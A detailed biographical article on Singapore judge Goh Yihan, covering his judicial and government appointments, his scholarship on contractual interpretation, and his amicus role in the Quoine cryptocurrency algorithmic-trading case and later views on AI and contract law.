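# Goh Yihan: contract law scholar, law dean and Singapore judge

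## Who is Goh Yihan, and what posts has he held?

Goh Yihan (born 1981) is a Singapore judge and contract law scholar. He has been a Judge of the Appellate Division of the High Court since 1 October 2026. Just before that, he was a Deputy Attorney-General for 21 months at the Attorney-General's Chambers, the government's legal office. Earlier, he spent two and a half years as a trial judge and about fourteen years teaching law, the last five as dean of the law school at Singapore Management University (SMU).

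Many biographies of Goh are out of date. An older profile on the judiciary's website, Singapore Courts, ends with the High Court judgeship he took up in October 2023, and others end with his time at the Attorney-General's Chambers. His present appointment dates from 1 October 2026. The list of announcements in Singapore Courts' *News and speeches* gives that date, as does AsiaOne's *Justice Hoo Sheau Peng appointed Court of Appeal judge* (2026), published on 25 September, the day the Prime Minister's Office announced the appointment.

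### The court he sits in

The Supreme Court of Singapore consists of the Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, and the High Court. The High Court has a General Division, which holds trials, and an Appellate Division, which hears the civil appeals that the law does not assign to the Court of Appeal. Someone who loses a contract trial in the General Division will therefore often appeal to judges like Goh, and the Court of Appeal may never hear the case.

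This arrangement dates only from 2021. The Singapore newspaper Tabla credits it to Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon and reports that it let the courts hear and resolve appeals more efficiently. When Goh joined, the Appellate Division had five of the Supreme Court's 32 judges. That total includes senior judges, who are former judges the President brings back for fixed terms to hear specific cases. AsiaOne's *Supreme Court announces appointments, reappointments of judges and senior judges* (2026) counted only four judges in the division by 1 December, because its president, Woo Bih Li, is about to become a senior judge. Kannan Ramesh will become the division's third president on 31 December.

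The Singapore International Commercial Court, whose bench includes 25 international judges, is formally a division of the General Division. It tried Quoine, the cryptocurrency case in which Goh later assisted the Court of Appeal.

The President appoints all these judges, but in effect the Prime Minister proposes each name and the President may decline it. *Retirement of Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon and Appointment of Justice Sushil Nair* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office in July, describes the President as acting in his own discretion and in concurrence with the Prime Minister's advice. The Constitution uses the same formula for the other judges.

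### Clerk, lecturer, dean

*Appointment of Judge of the High Court and Judicial Commissioners* (Prime Minister's Office, 2022) gives the fullest official account of Goh's early career. He graduated from the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2006 with a first-class law degree, as valedictorian, and went straight to the Supreme Court. He was first a Justices' Law Clerk, one of the young graduates who research points of law for the judges, and then an Assistant Registrar, an officer who handles procedural matters before trial. The judges he assisted included then Chief Justice Chan Sek Keong, according to Singapore Management University's (2021) English version of a profile in the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

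He left the Supreme Court in 2008 after two years and joined the NUS law faculty as a Teaching Assistant. He earned a Master of Laws (LLM) from Harvard in 2010. In 2011 he was called to the Singapore Bar, which qualified him to argue in court, and became an assistant professor. His subjects were contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), the Singapore legal system and the interpretation of statutes. In 2012 he and the judge Andrew Phang published a textbook on Singapore contract law.

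In 2014 he moved to SMU as an associate professor, and in January 2016 he became Associate Dean (Research). In September 2016 the university began a global search for a successor to Yeo Tiong Min, who had been dean since 2012. After nearly half a year, it chose Goh. He took over in July 2017, aged 35, for a five-year term, and was the youngest dean in SMU's history. According to the Lianhe Zaobao profile, the search found nobody more suitable. That may well be right, but the profile is friendly and the university republished it, so it is not strong evidence on the point. SMU made him a full professor in July 2019.

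In the same profile, Goh thought a younger law school had the energy to try new fields, such as cross-border business law and the mediation of technological disputes. He said he focused mostly on preparing students for practice, and he worked on a redesign of the curriculum. He wanted applicants who were diligent, creative and keen to help people. He was not worried when the newspaper raised Singapore's surplus of lawyers. A government survey in November 2020 had put the employment rate of SMU's law graduates at 95.5%, and he thought graduates were more likely to be disappointed by missing out on the firm they wanted. He said the hardest part of the pandemic had been keeping teaching standards up and assessing students fairly.

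The school changed its name during his deanship, in the first half of 2021. The Straits Times still called it the SMU School of Law on 12 January, but by mid-May the university was calling it the Yong Pung How School of Law, after Singapore's Chief Justice from 1990 to 2006. Official biographies use the new name for Goh's whole time there, although he joined in 2014, before the change.

Goh became one of three new Senior Counsel on 11 January 2021, at the ceremony that opens the legal year. There were 91 Senior Counsel in all, according to The Straits Times. Yong introduced the title when he was Chief Justice, partly to recognise the country's most skilled advocates (Singapore Management University, 2024). It is the local counterpart of King's Counsel in England and is held by a few legal academics as well as courtroom lawyers.

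The title was notable because Goh's official biographies list no time in a law firm. His courtroom advocacy had largely been as an amicus curiae (Latin for "friend of the court"), a lawyer who gives a court independent legal argument without representing either side. In an ordinary appeal, judges rely on the parties' lawyers, who are each trying to win, to find the best arguments. This works less well when the legal question is new or the answer will affect many people outside the courtroom, so the court may ask an amicus to help. By May 2021, the Supreme Court had asked Goh to do so five times.

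In one of the five cases, Thomson Medical, a private healthcare company, faced a claim over a mix-up in fertility treatment. Goh, as an amicus rather than a party, put his own views on the law to a Court of Appeal of five judges in 2015. The court did not have to accept his submissions and did not accept all of them, but Phang, who wrote the judgment, praised his "masterly integration of theory and practice". One might discount the compliment a little because Phang was also Goh's co-author by then, but the repeat invitations to act as amicus are stronger evidence of Goh's standing.

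### To the bench, to government and back

Goh's term as dean ran out at the end of June 2022, and he became a Judicial Commissioner the next day. He has held four public offices since:

| Office | Dates | President who made the appointment | Nature of the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial Commissioner | 1 July 2022 to 30 September 2023 | Halimah Yacob | A judge's powers, for a fixed period |
| Judge of the High Court | 1 October 2023 to 31 December 2024 | Halimah Yacob | A lasting seat, hearing cases in the General Division |
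| Deputy Attorney-General | 1 January 2025 to 30 September 2026 | Tharman Shanmugaratnam | Senior law officer of the government, for a fixed term |
| Judge of the Appellate Division | Since 1 October 2026 | Tharman Shanmugaratnam | A lasting seat, hearing civil appeals |

The first two posts differ in tenure. Ang (2025) explained in *2 Court of Appeal judges among 5 Supreme Court appointments* that a judicial commissioner exercises the powers of a judge for a fixed period. Goh was appointed for two years under Article 95(4)(a) of the Constitution. A High Court judge is appointed under Article 95(1) and can ordinarily serve until 65. The temporary post often leads to the permanent one. All seven of the sitting or retiring judges in the Prime Minister's Office's *Appointments and Reappointment of Supreme Court Judges, Senior Judges, Presiding Judge* (2023), including Goh, had started as judicial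 commissioners. Goh became a High Court judge after fifteen months.

His work changed little when he was promoted from Judicial Commissioner to judge. As a Judicial Commissioner he heard cases from the court's specialised lists in banking and finance, complex commercial disputes, company law, insolvency, trusts, intellectual property and tort. These were close to the subjects he had taught, with a good deal of insolvency and finance added. The Prime Minister's Office's *Appointment of Deputy Attorney-General (Nov 2024)* (2024) describes his work as a judge in nearly the same terms, but lists "intellectual property or information technology" where the earlier description had only intellectual property. The longer phrase seems to be just the court's own label for a class of case, since AsiaOne gives almost the same pairing for another judge, Dedar Singh Gill.

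The 2024 announcement was that Goh would leave the bench to become a Deputy Attorney-General. He joined three other deputies who share the work of the Attorney-General, who is both the government's legal adviser and the public prosecutor. The President appoints both judges and deputies, but a deputy acts for the state in cases that judges decide, so Goh had to resign his judgeship before he could begin.

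Several other Singapore judges have left the bench for government legal posts. Lee Seiu Kin left in 2002 to become Second Solicitor-General, another of the government's law officers, and returned as a judge in 2006. Tan Siong Thye was Deputy Attorney-General for about two years from February 2015 and was back in the High Court by April 2017. Ang Cheng Hock resigned as a judge to become a Deputy Attorney-General in October 2022. He has since returned to the bench and now sits in the Court of Appeal.

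By September 2026 Goh oversaw the Chambers' civil division and advocacy group, and the crime division's international legal cooperation team, which deals with other states over criminal cases. He cannot have overseen all three from the start, because Ang was still in charge of the civil division and the advocacy group in April 2025 (Prime Minister's Office, 2025).

He also argued for the state in court. In *Jumaat bin Mohamed Sayed and others v Attorney-General* (2025), four prisoners went to the Singapore Court of Appeal to challenge provisions of the Misuse of Drugs Act that presume parts of an offence unless the accused disproves them. Singapore Law Watch reported that Goh argued the presumption of innocence is a common law rule outside the Constitution. The five judges rejected the challenge. In November 2025 he led the prosecution's side when Pritam Singh, the head of the opposition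 Workers' Party, appealed against two convictions for giving false answers to a parliamentary committee. The High Court dismissed the appeal on 4 December.

His two-year term as deputy would have run to the end of 2026, but he left three months early for the Appellate Division. He had first become a Judicial Commissioner four years and three months before, and had spent 21 of those months away from the bench. That was quick compared with See Kee Oon, who had been a judicial commissioner or judge for nine and a half years when he joined the same division in October 2023. Goh's academic standing probably helped, since much of an appeal judge's work is argument about what the law is, with fewer witnesses and disputed facts than a trial. The announcements give careers and dates but no reasons for the appointments.

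He has stayed involved in legal education throughout these moves. While still dean, he was a vice-president of the Singapore Academy of Law, which publishes legal works and trains practitioners. He also sat on the boards of the Singapore Judicial College, which trains judges, and the Singapore Institute of Legal Education. He now chairs the Academy's publications committee, co-chairs its committee on learning and professional development, and is a vice-chairperson of the Institute's board. The textbook he wrote with Phang, who is now a senior judge, reached its third edition in 2026.

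## What did he contribute to contract law?

Goh's main subject as a scholar was contractual interpretation, or how courts decide what the words of a contract mean. The Court of Appeal restated this part of Singapore law in 2008, the year he left the Supreme Court for academia. He spent much of the next decade working out what the new rules meant and where they conflicted with the Evidence Act. His book *The Interpretation of Contracts in Singapore* (2018) was the first for Singapore practitioners to focus on the topic.

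Litigators can use the book to look up what evidence a court will accept about a disputed term, and lawyers drafting contracts can see which terms to use and which to leave out. It covers common clauses in property, construction, joint venture and intellectual property contracts. It also covers specific types of clause, such as promises of confidentiality and restraints of trade, which limit a person's freedom to compete.

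Goh and Andrew Phang wrote *Contract Law in Singapore* (2012), a general reference work. The first edition ran to 748 pages, and a second followed in 2021. The book is easy to confuse with *The Law of Contract in Singapore*, which came out a month after the first edition. Phang was general editor of the later book and wrote it with Goh and three SMU academics. The Singapore Academy of Law's *New book on contract law written from a local perspective* (2012) described it as the first textbook on Singapore contract law by a panel of local scholars for local readers.

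### When can a court look outside the contract?

When two parties disagree about a written contract, one of them usually wants to show the judge extrinsic evidence, which is material from outside the document, such as a brochure, emails from the negotiations or how both sides behaved after signing. Letting all of it in makes trials slower and more expensive and leaves everyone unsure whether a signed document means what it seems to mean, but if judges exclude it all, they may enforce a meaning that neither side intended.

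The traditional answer is the parol evidence rule. If the parties meant a document to contain their whole agreement, neither can use extrinsic evidence to contradict, vary, add to or subtract from its terms. Singapore's Evidence Act, modelled on an Indian Act of 1872, contains this rule. But it was unclear how freely a judge could use the background to explain a term, as opposed to changing it.

The Court of Appeal took up that question in Zurich Insurance v B-Gold (2008). It held that a judge may look at the background even when the words seem clear, because sometimes only the background reveals that they are not. Goh (2013), in *The New Contractual Interpretation in Singapore*, set out the court's three conditions for letting such evidence in:

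- It is relevant, meaning that it would affect how a reasonable person would have understood the document.
- It was reasonably available to all the parties.
- It relates to a clear or obvious context.

The judge then reads the contract against that background. If this shows that the plain words have a second plausible meaning or produce an absurd result, the judge may adopt another meaning, but only one that the words can support. If the parties wrote down the wrong words, the better remedy may be rectification, in which a court corrects the document. In Zurich, the trial judge had treated an entire exclusion clause in an insurance policy as inoperable. The Court of Appeal held that this rewrote the contract.

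One example is Sandar Aung v Parkway Hospitals (2007), an earlier case that the court approved. A patient went into hospital for an angioplasty, a procedure to widen a blocked artery. The patient's child signed an estimate of S$15,227.30 and an undertaking to pay "all charges, expenses and liabilities" the patient incurred. There were complications, and the final bill was far higher than the estimate, but on its plain words the undertaking covered all of it.

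The estimate would meet all three Zurich conditions because a reasonable reader would take it into account, both sides had a copy, and it clearly concerned one procedure. When read alongside the estimate, "all charges" could mean all charges for the angioplasty, which is how the Court of Appeal read the phrase.

### The limits in the Evidence Act

Zurich drew heavily on the English judge Lord Hoffmann, whose approach gives context a very large role. In the 2013 article, Goh mainly argued that Singapore could not adopt all of that approach, because the Evidence Act still depends on an old distinction between two kinds of ambiguity.

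A patent ambiguity is visible on the page, like a blank space in a will. Section 95 of the Act bars evidence to fill the gap. A latent ambiguity appears only when someone applies the words to the facts. In the Act's illustration, a man agrees to sell "my white horse" but owns two white horses. Evidence may then show which horse he meant.

Goh thought the Act and the Zurich decision could be reconciled by separating two uses of evidence. A judge can almost always look at the background to find out whether there is an ambiguity. But on his reading, the Act allows a judge to use the background to choose a meaning other than the plain one only if the ambiguity is latent. On this basis, he criticised the Court of Appeal for suggesting in Master Marine v Labroy Offshore (2012) that judges should turn to extrinsic evidence when a performance bond (a promise to pay if a contractor fails to perform)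 is patently ambiguous. If the court meant that such evidence could resolve the ambiguity, Goh wrote, section 95 quite clearly prohibits it.

He also pointed out that the three Zurich conditions are not in the Act, but defended them as applications of its general provisions on relevance. This defence seems to me the weakest step in the article, because it uses provisions that admit evidence to justify conditions that exclude it.

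He thought that if the law needed reform, Parliament should delete the provisions on patent and latent ambiguity and add a clear provision for the contextual approach. He did not want judges to solve the problem with a "liberal" reading of an old statute, because that would change the law without Parliament's consent. He was not sure how much difference reform would make. The UK Supreme Court had held in 2011 that judges must apply unambiguous language, so English law might already have been moving back towards the Singapore position.

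The Singapore courts have also become more cautious. In Sembcorp Marine v PPL Holdings (2013), the Court of Appeal required parties to set out in their pleadings (the documents that state each side's case before trial) the extrinsic facts they rely on. Goh worried that lawyers might not know why a fact mattered until they had seen the other side's documents.

Three years later, Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon gave the court's judgment in *Yap Son On v Ding Pei Zhen* (2016), a dispute over whether "19%" meant a share of what one man had received or of all the company's shares after listing. As Conventus Law (2016) summarised it, Menon said that judges should use extrinsic evidence to interpret a contract only if its language was ambiguous, and found the wording in this case clear. Taken literally, that contradicts Zurich, but the two are easier to reconcile on Goh's view that a judge may look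 freely for ambiguity and must find it before departing from the plain meaning.

### Should negotiations count?

Goh's most ambitious argument was that Singapore courts should drop the rule against using the parties' negotiations before signing to interpret their contract. English judges generally follow this rule, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reaffirmed it in 2009. The court in Zurich was less strict. It said there should be no "absolute or rigid prohibition" on such evidence, although it expected the evidence would normally fail its conditions. Goh (2013), in *The Case for Departing from the Exclusionary Rule Against Prior Negotiations*, thought this too tentative. He argued that the Singapore courts were free to drop the rule because judges had made it and it was not in the Evidence Act.

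Goh (2014), in *A Wrong Turn in History*, argued that the rule against using prior negotiations to interpret a contract rests on a mistake, although its supporters often point to its age. Through most of the 19th century, English judges treated negotiations like any other extrinsic evidence. A party could not use them to change a contract but could use them to explain a latent ambiguity. In Macdonald v Longbottom, for example, the judges used an earlier conversation to work out which wool "your wool" meant.

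Goh traced the mistake to Inglis v Buttery (1878), a dispute over who should pay for extra plating on a ship. The lower court had considered a sentence the parties had deleted from the contract. The House of Lords disapproved, and two of its judges spoke so broadly that they seemed to exclude negotiations altogether. In Goh's view, they had confused changing a contract with explaining it.

Shortly before 1971, Chitty, a leading treatise on contracts, stated the exclusion of evidence of negotiations as a general rule. Goh examined six cases it cited for the rule and found that only one supported it. In 1971, Lord Wilberforce rejected such evidence in Prenn v Simmonds because it was "unhelpful", and later judges treated his speech as settling the matter.

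The work on Chitty's six cases is strong, but it does not show that the rule is new. Goh himself says that two senior judges said something very similar in 1878. A rule that began with a mistake can also become good law if there are sound reasons to keep it, so history alone cannot support the argument.

Goh accepted this and turned to the reasons for excluding negotiations. The best one is that contract law is objective. A contract means what a reasonable person would have understood it to mean, and negotiations often show only what each side privately wanted. He replied that they sometimes also record facts that both sides knew, which can help in interpreting the contract. Excluding them also saves time and money, but he thought this mattered less than getting the interpretation right.

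His proposal would probably change fewer results than it first appears. He would still exclude negotiations that reveal only private intentions or fail the Act's test of ambiguity. Its main benefit would be getting judges to give the real reason for excluding evidence. Goh used the phrase "mental gymnastics" for reasoning like that in Sheng Siong Supermarket v Carilla (2011), where the High Court wanted to consider an unfinished contract and avoided the rule by classing it as a product of the negotiations rather than part of them.

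In Sembcorp, the Court of Appeal left open whether judges could interpret a contract using the parties' negotiations or their conduct after signing. Some years later there was still no authoritative ruling on later conduct, so the court took over a set of appeals from the Appellate Division in which the parties relied on it.

### The printer case

As a Judicial Commissioner, Goh had to apply Zurich himself in *Konica Minolta Business Solutions Asia Pte Ltd v NPE Print Communications* (2023). NPE, a printing company, had ordered an industrial printer for about S$1.66 million including tax. It paid the 20% down payment in two instalments, both some months after delivery. The machine had problems for months and broke down completely in April 2020. Konica sued for the remaining 80%, and NPE counterclaimed for its losses.

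Konica argued that the signed order form contained the whole agreement. NPE relied on an earlier written proposal that described what the printer could do. Goh therefore had to decide, before interpreting the contract, whether the parties intended the form to be complete. Under Zurich, a court presumes they did if the document looks complete, but it may consider extrinsic evidence in deciding.

Goh found that the form looked incomplete. It gave no date for paying the balance, mentioned a service plan without describing the service and marked the maintenance scheme "TBA". It also had no clause limiting the agreement to its own terms. Konica insisted that nothing was missing but also asked him to imply a term about when the balance was due, and he wrote that it "cannot have it both ways".

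That passage draws on another of his academic interests, the line between interpreting the words of a contract and implying a term the parties left out. He had discussed it in a case note on the Sheng Siong decision, *Contractual Interpretation in Singapore* (2012), and covered both subjects in a book chapter, *The Interpretation and Implication of Contractual Terms in Singapore* (2020). In the printer case he held that the agreement included terms from the proposal and that Konica had broken the contract. He awarded NPE S$894,910 and allowed Konica a smaller claim for print charges.

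### His influence on the courts

Goh's profile on bepress, a site that hosts scholars' work, lists 96 articles. According to the profile, the Singapore courts and Malaysia's Federal Court have cited his work multiple times, and he has given expert evidence on Singapore law to courts in Canada and Australia. Academics often write these profiles themselves, but such claims are easy to check.

One citation is in *Toh Eng Tiah v Jiang Angelina and another appeal* (2021), a dispute between former lovers over money he had given her. They had signed a loan agreement, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether extrinsic evidence could show that it was a sham. The court quoted the explanation in *Contract Law in Singapore* that the parol evidence rule reflects the objective approach to contracts, promotes certainty and helps ensure that courts get the best evidence. It reasoned that the rule presupposes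 a real contract and so does not apply to a sham. But Phang wrote the judgment and was quoting his own book, so the citation is weak evidence of Goh's influence on other judges.

Goh's work as an amicus is better evidence that judges valued his views, even when they disagreed with him. In the fertility case, the clinic had used a stranger's sperm instead of the husband's, and the mother sued for negligence, claiming the cost of raising the child, among other things. The trial judge, Choo (2015), rejected that claim in *ACB v Thomson Medical Pte Ltd*, and she appealed.

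Such a claim seems to treat a healthy child as a loss. At a hearing in October 2016, Goh proposed to the Court of Appeal a way to avoid this problem using contract law. The claim could rest on the clinic's failure to deliver the outcome it had promised, so the parents would not have to say anything about the child's worth.

In *ACB v Thomson Medical Pte Ltd* (2017), the Singapore Court of Appeal still rejected the claim for upkeep on public policy grounds, holding that it was inconsistent with the obligations of parenthood and the nature of the parent-child relationship. But the court compensated the mother for a new kind of loss, to her interest in "genetic affinity", meaning the biological ties she had expected within her family. It set the award at 30% of the cost of raising the child, which is an odd measure because it had just refused to award those costs. Phang's praise for Goh's "masterly"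 submissions comes from the same judgment.

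## How did a cryptocurrency dispute lead him to contracts made by algorithms?

While Goh was dean at SMU, the Singapore Court of Appeal appointed him as amicus in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades that no human had decided to make. It became the leading Singapore case on contracts made by algorithms. Five judges heard the appeal in October 2019 and decided it by four to one the following February. Chief Justice Menon wrote for the majority, which included Phang.

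### The trades of 19 April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin (BTC) and ether (ETH). It also placed its own orders there so that customers could usually find someone to trade with, and it did about 98% of this "market-making". The program placing these orders took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost its price data and stopped placing new orders to trade BTC for ETH. No warning appeared because the setting that triggers one was off.

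Over the next six days the number of remaining orders fell. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ETH from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions using a nearly empty list of orders and calculated that the customers might not be able to repay. It then automatically bought ETH for them at the best price on offer to pay off the loans.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading company whose software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed the software almost alone and given it a fallback price so that it would keep running if there were too few orders. For sales of ether, the fallback was 10 BTC for 1 ETH, when the going rate was about 0.04 BTC.

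The result was 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH, worth about 12.4 BTC at the market rate of about 0.04 BTC per ETH, and the exchange credited it with about 3,092.5 BTC. The buyers did not have most of that bitcoin in their accounts. One of them, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 BTC, but the software had sold some 3,000 on its behalf.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms said a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that uploading the statement without alerting users did not make it part of the contract. The judges also refused to imply a power to cancel, because it would contradict the express term. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades rested on a mistake.

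### Why the law of mistake fitted badly

People are usually bound by contracts they misunderstood. The doctrine of unilateral mistake is an exception that applies when one party is mistaken and the other knows it, or in some cases ought to know. Singapore has two versions of the doctrine, one in the common law and one in equity, a body of principles that judges developed to soften the common law's stricter rules.

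| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party must have known | Actual knowledge of the mistake | At least constructive knowledge: a reasonable person in their position would have known |
| Anything more? | No | Unconscionable conduct in relation to the mistake |
| Which mistakes count | Mistakes about a fundamental term | Possibly others too, but the court left this open |
| Effect | The contract is void, so it never existed | The contract is voidable, so it stands unless someone has it set aside |

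Someone who deliberately ignores the obvious has actual knowledge. Whether a contract is void or voidable can matter to outsiders. If B2C2 had resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer, a court applying equity could have refused to undo the original trade.

The requirement that a mistake be about a term is stricter than it sounds. In Smith v Hughes (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats he thought were old and refused them when they turned out to be new. For the mistake to excuse him, the farmer had to know that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats, not just that he thought the oats were old.

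All of this assumes that two people dealt with each other and that a judge can ask what one knew about the other when they agreed. In Quoine, nobody on either side knew that a contract was being made, let alone at what price. If only B2C2's knowledge at that moment counted, a company could escape the doctrine by trading through software. Looking instead at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program raised another problem, because the mistake had not happened yet.

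### What Goh argued

Goh suggested that the court first ask how computerised trading systems form contracts. The common law doctrine is about whether the parties really agreed, and the court explained this with a passage from *The Law of Contract in Singapore*, a 2012 book Goh co-wrote.

The majority took up his suggestion. It drew on a 2007 English case about software that issued insurance policies automatically. Those policies bound the insurers before they knew about them, because the insurers had chosen to do business that way. On the same reasoning, B2C2 and the buyers had a contract as soon as one program accepted the other's offer.

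Goh's next point concerned deterministic algorithms, which he and the trial judge, Simon Thorley, both defined as algorithms that always produce the same output from the same input. Such a program can only carry out its programmer's decisions, so Goh argued that the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, and that it is most concrete while the programmer is writing the program. Here he was supporting Thorley, who had already looked to the programmer's state of mind. Goh's more distinctive contribution was to start with how the contract was formed.

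He had also noticed the timing problem. He cited an article by Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, who suggested that a programmer's state of mind might carry forward to the trade unless someone had since changed the code in a way that conflicted with it.

Finally, he argued that a court must use objective evidence to establish what a person actually knew, even though that knowledge is subjective. His example was Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), where the sellers had made an offer in the wrong terms. The judge relied on the earlier negotiations and evidence of trade practice to conclude that the buyer could not reasonably have taken the offer at face value. The majority agreed with this passage and quoted it from paragraph 137 of his submissions on mistake. At the end of the judgment, Menon called the submissions "characteristically thorough, meticulously researched and extremely clear".

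### What the majority added

The majority went further, holding that the relevant period lasts from the programming until the contract is made, and that the knowledge of whoever is running the algorithm can count too. Otherwise, someone could discover a fault after the program was finished, leave it running and keep the profits.

It also set out a test for the programming stage. The test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

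Boonen had not done so. Thorley had accepted that the fallback price was mainly meant to keep the software running and protect B2C2 against the unexpected. Boonen had reduced it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 BTC and then to 10. He thought trades at that price were unlikely but did not rule them out, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The majority said he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" to have known of the buyers' mistake.

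The majority also held against Quoine that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, because the software had bought at the best available price, as it was supposed to. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Menon acknowledged that this might be enough to defeat the common law defence. The programmer test was therefore less essential to the result than its later fame suggests.

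B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, with damages to be decided separately. It had also argued that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, meaning as property for B2C2's benefit. Goh had made submissions on whether bitcoin can be held on trust. The judges thanked him for his help, without saying which answer he favoured, and left the question open because the parties had not contested it at trial. But they rejected the trust claim because Quoine had never intended to create a trust. Quoine did not have to hold coins matching the balances it showed customers, so it was more like a bank that owes its depositors money.

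### Objections to the programmer test

While the judges were still considering the appeal, Mik (2019) and Kelvin Low sharply criticised the trial judge's version of the test in a blog post, *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*. They argued that it was unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer "a la Nostradamus".

The majority replied that programmers need to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one, and that the court can also consider anything the programmers learn before the trade.

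This is a good but partial answer. Low and Mik had further objections, which Fu, a law student at NUS, summarised in the article *Algorithmic Contracts*. A program may be deterministic while the market is not, so a price that was sensible when someone chose it can be absurd by the time of the trade. Large programs also have many authors, who often follow instructions from a boss or client, and some companies buy ready-made software. B2C2 was a simpler case because Boonen both wrote its program and ran the business.

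The majority's rule about people running an algorithm helps a little here, because a company that learns of a fault and leaves its software on cannot rely on the programmer's innocence. But the rule is little use when the trades take milliseconds and everyone is asleep.

Lord Mance, the English judge who dissented, agreed that the common law could not help Quoine, but he would have undone the trades in equity. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have had to see the trades as the result of a gross error. He found this easy to answer because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

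Mance thought it was unconscionable to keep a windfall after recognising it as the result of a major error. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and did not accept that people who use them agree to be bound by obvious malfunctions.

The majority answered that Mance's approach gave the parties an imaginary last look at the trade. They had chosen a way of trading that did not include one, and had not bargained for a right to review the results. In the majority's view, the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, and his surprise suggested, if anything, that he had not planned to exploit a fault. On the bargaining point, Mance replied that people could also write contract terms to deal with most other mistakes, yet the law still gives them relief.

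Mance's result seems fairer between B2C2 and the two customers, who had done nothing to cause the fault. The majority's rule gives traders more certainty and tends to leave the loss with Quoine, which made the error and wrote the exchange's terms. But the rule could be much harsher on an ordinary user whose own algorithm goes wrong, because, as Fu pointed out, such a user usually has no chance to negotiate a right to cancel.

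### What if the software can learn?

The majority's reasoning was about deterministic software. A non-deterministic system can give different outputs for the same input, as generative AI often does, and some systems change their behaviour as they take in new data. An offer made by either kind of system is much harder to treat as the programmer's decision.

The distinction between the two is also less clear than the labels suggest. The court said that B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input and that it could not develop its own responses, but these are different properties. A trained machine-learning model can give the same answer every time even though its builders could not have predicted that answer.

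Goh discussed fully autonomous systems in a keynote speech in November 2021, at an online forum that SMU held with Fudan University in China. According to SMU City Perspectives' *How Technology Development Poses New Challenges to Commercial Law* (2021), he first explained why Quoine had lost: the algorithms had stayed within the prices they were programmed to accept. (The article refers to the state of mind of the "platform programmer", but the programmer who mattered was B2C2's.)

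He then suggested that there might be economic reasons to make an autonomous AI a legal person, as the law already does with companies. The AI could then be a party to contracts in its own right. This might let the people behind the system shift their legal risks onto it. He therefore thought organisations might have to set up a fund to pay for the AI's errors, and the AI might need insurance.

He also said lawyers should no longer be tied to the "old strictures of the common law", because forcing new technology into traditional doctrines often distorts the law. This was bolder than the majority's view in Quoine, which was that judges could adapt existing law in small steps and that fundamental redesign might be a matter for legislation.

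Goh also said in the speech that it was unclear who inherits virtual assets, and he worried that faked documents and videos would make it harder for courts to establish facts. He wanted new law, more awareness among lawyers, and technology that could counter the fakes without making the courts less accessible.

By October 2024 Goh was a High Court judge, and he was more cautious. Goh (2024), in *The Next Generation*, a speech to SMU law students, said that the logic of Quoine may not apply to non-deterministic systems. He listed some possibilities for deciding whose state of mind counts:

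- Attribute the programmer's or the user's state of mind to the system.
- Treat the system as an agent of its operator.
- Create a new type of intention for such systems.

He did not choose between them, which is understandable for a judge who might have had to decide the point. Each has difficulties. The programmer of a system that learns may not know what it will later offer, while the user may know the market but not the software. If the system is an agent, a court still has to decide what the agent "knew". Goh cited an article by Vincent Ooi that rejected the agency idea for contract formation. A new type of intention would avoid relying on a human's state of mind, but someone would have to define it.

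In *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, Cheong and Zou (2025) still considered the question unresolved. They found the programmer test workable for purely mechanical software but increasingly hard to apply to systems that learn, and noted that many modern systems combine both kinds. Other programs may also have written parts of the code. Cheong and Zou preferred to rely on statutes against unconscionable conduct. Australian legislation, for instance, lets a court examine a business's whole "system of conduct", which could include how it designs and uses its algorithms.

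Ooi and Soh (2020) argued in *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms* that with some automated software it may be impossible to find anyone with the necessary knowledge, and that the approach in Mance's dissent could then be a viable solution. Mance's test depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable trader, so it could work the same way whether or not the software was deterministic. However, it would be less certain which automated contracts are safe from challenge.

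Goh has also worked on these problems as an editor. *Law and Technology in Singapore* (Chesterman, Goh and Phang, 2021) introduces students and practitioners to new technologies and their effects on the law. It came out in October 2021, the month before his keynote. The second edition (Chesterman, Goh and Phang, 2025) is 900 pages long and adds material on AI and on Southeast Asia.

He and Lau Kwan Ho wrote the new edition's contract chapter, *Contract Law* (Lau and Goh 2025). It came out in March 2025, two months after Goh became Deputy Attorney-General. According to Truby's (2026) review of *Law and Technology in Singapore*, the chapter covers how the rules on forming and undoing contracts apply when machine-learning agents negotiate, and when computer code carries out the bargain. Truby does not report their conclusions.

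## What has he said and done about technology in legal education and practice?

Most of Goh's practical work on technology dates from his five years as dean of the law school at Singapore Management University (SMU). In January 2018, when he had been dean for half a year, two government bodies invited universities to compete for a five-year research programme on the governance of AI and data. Goh described SMU's bid when asked about his toughest decision as dean, in a Lianhe Zaobao profile that the university republished. The school wanted to focus on law and technology but was still building its expertise, and it might have written a long proposal without winning. He went ahead, and colleagues volunteered to cover subjects they had never researched.

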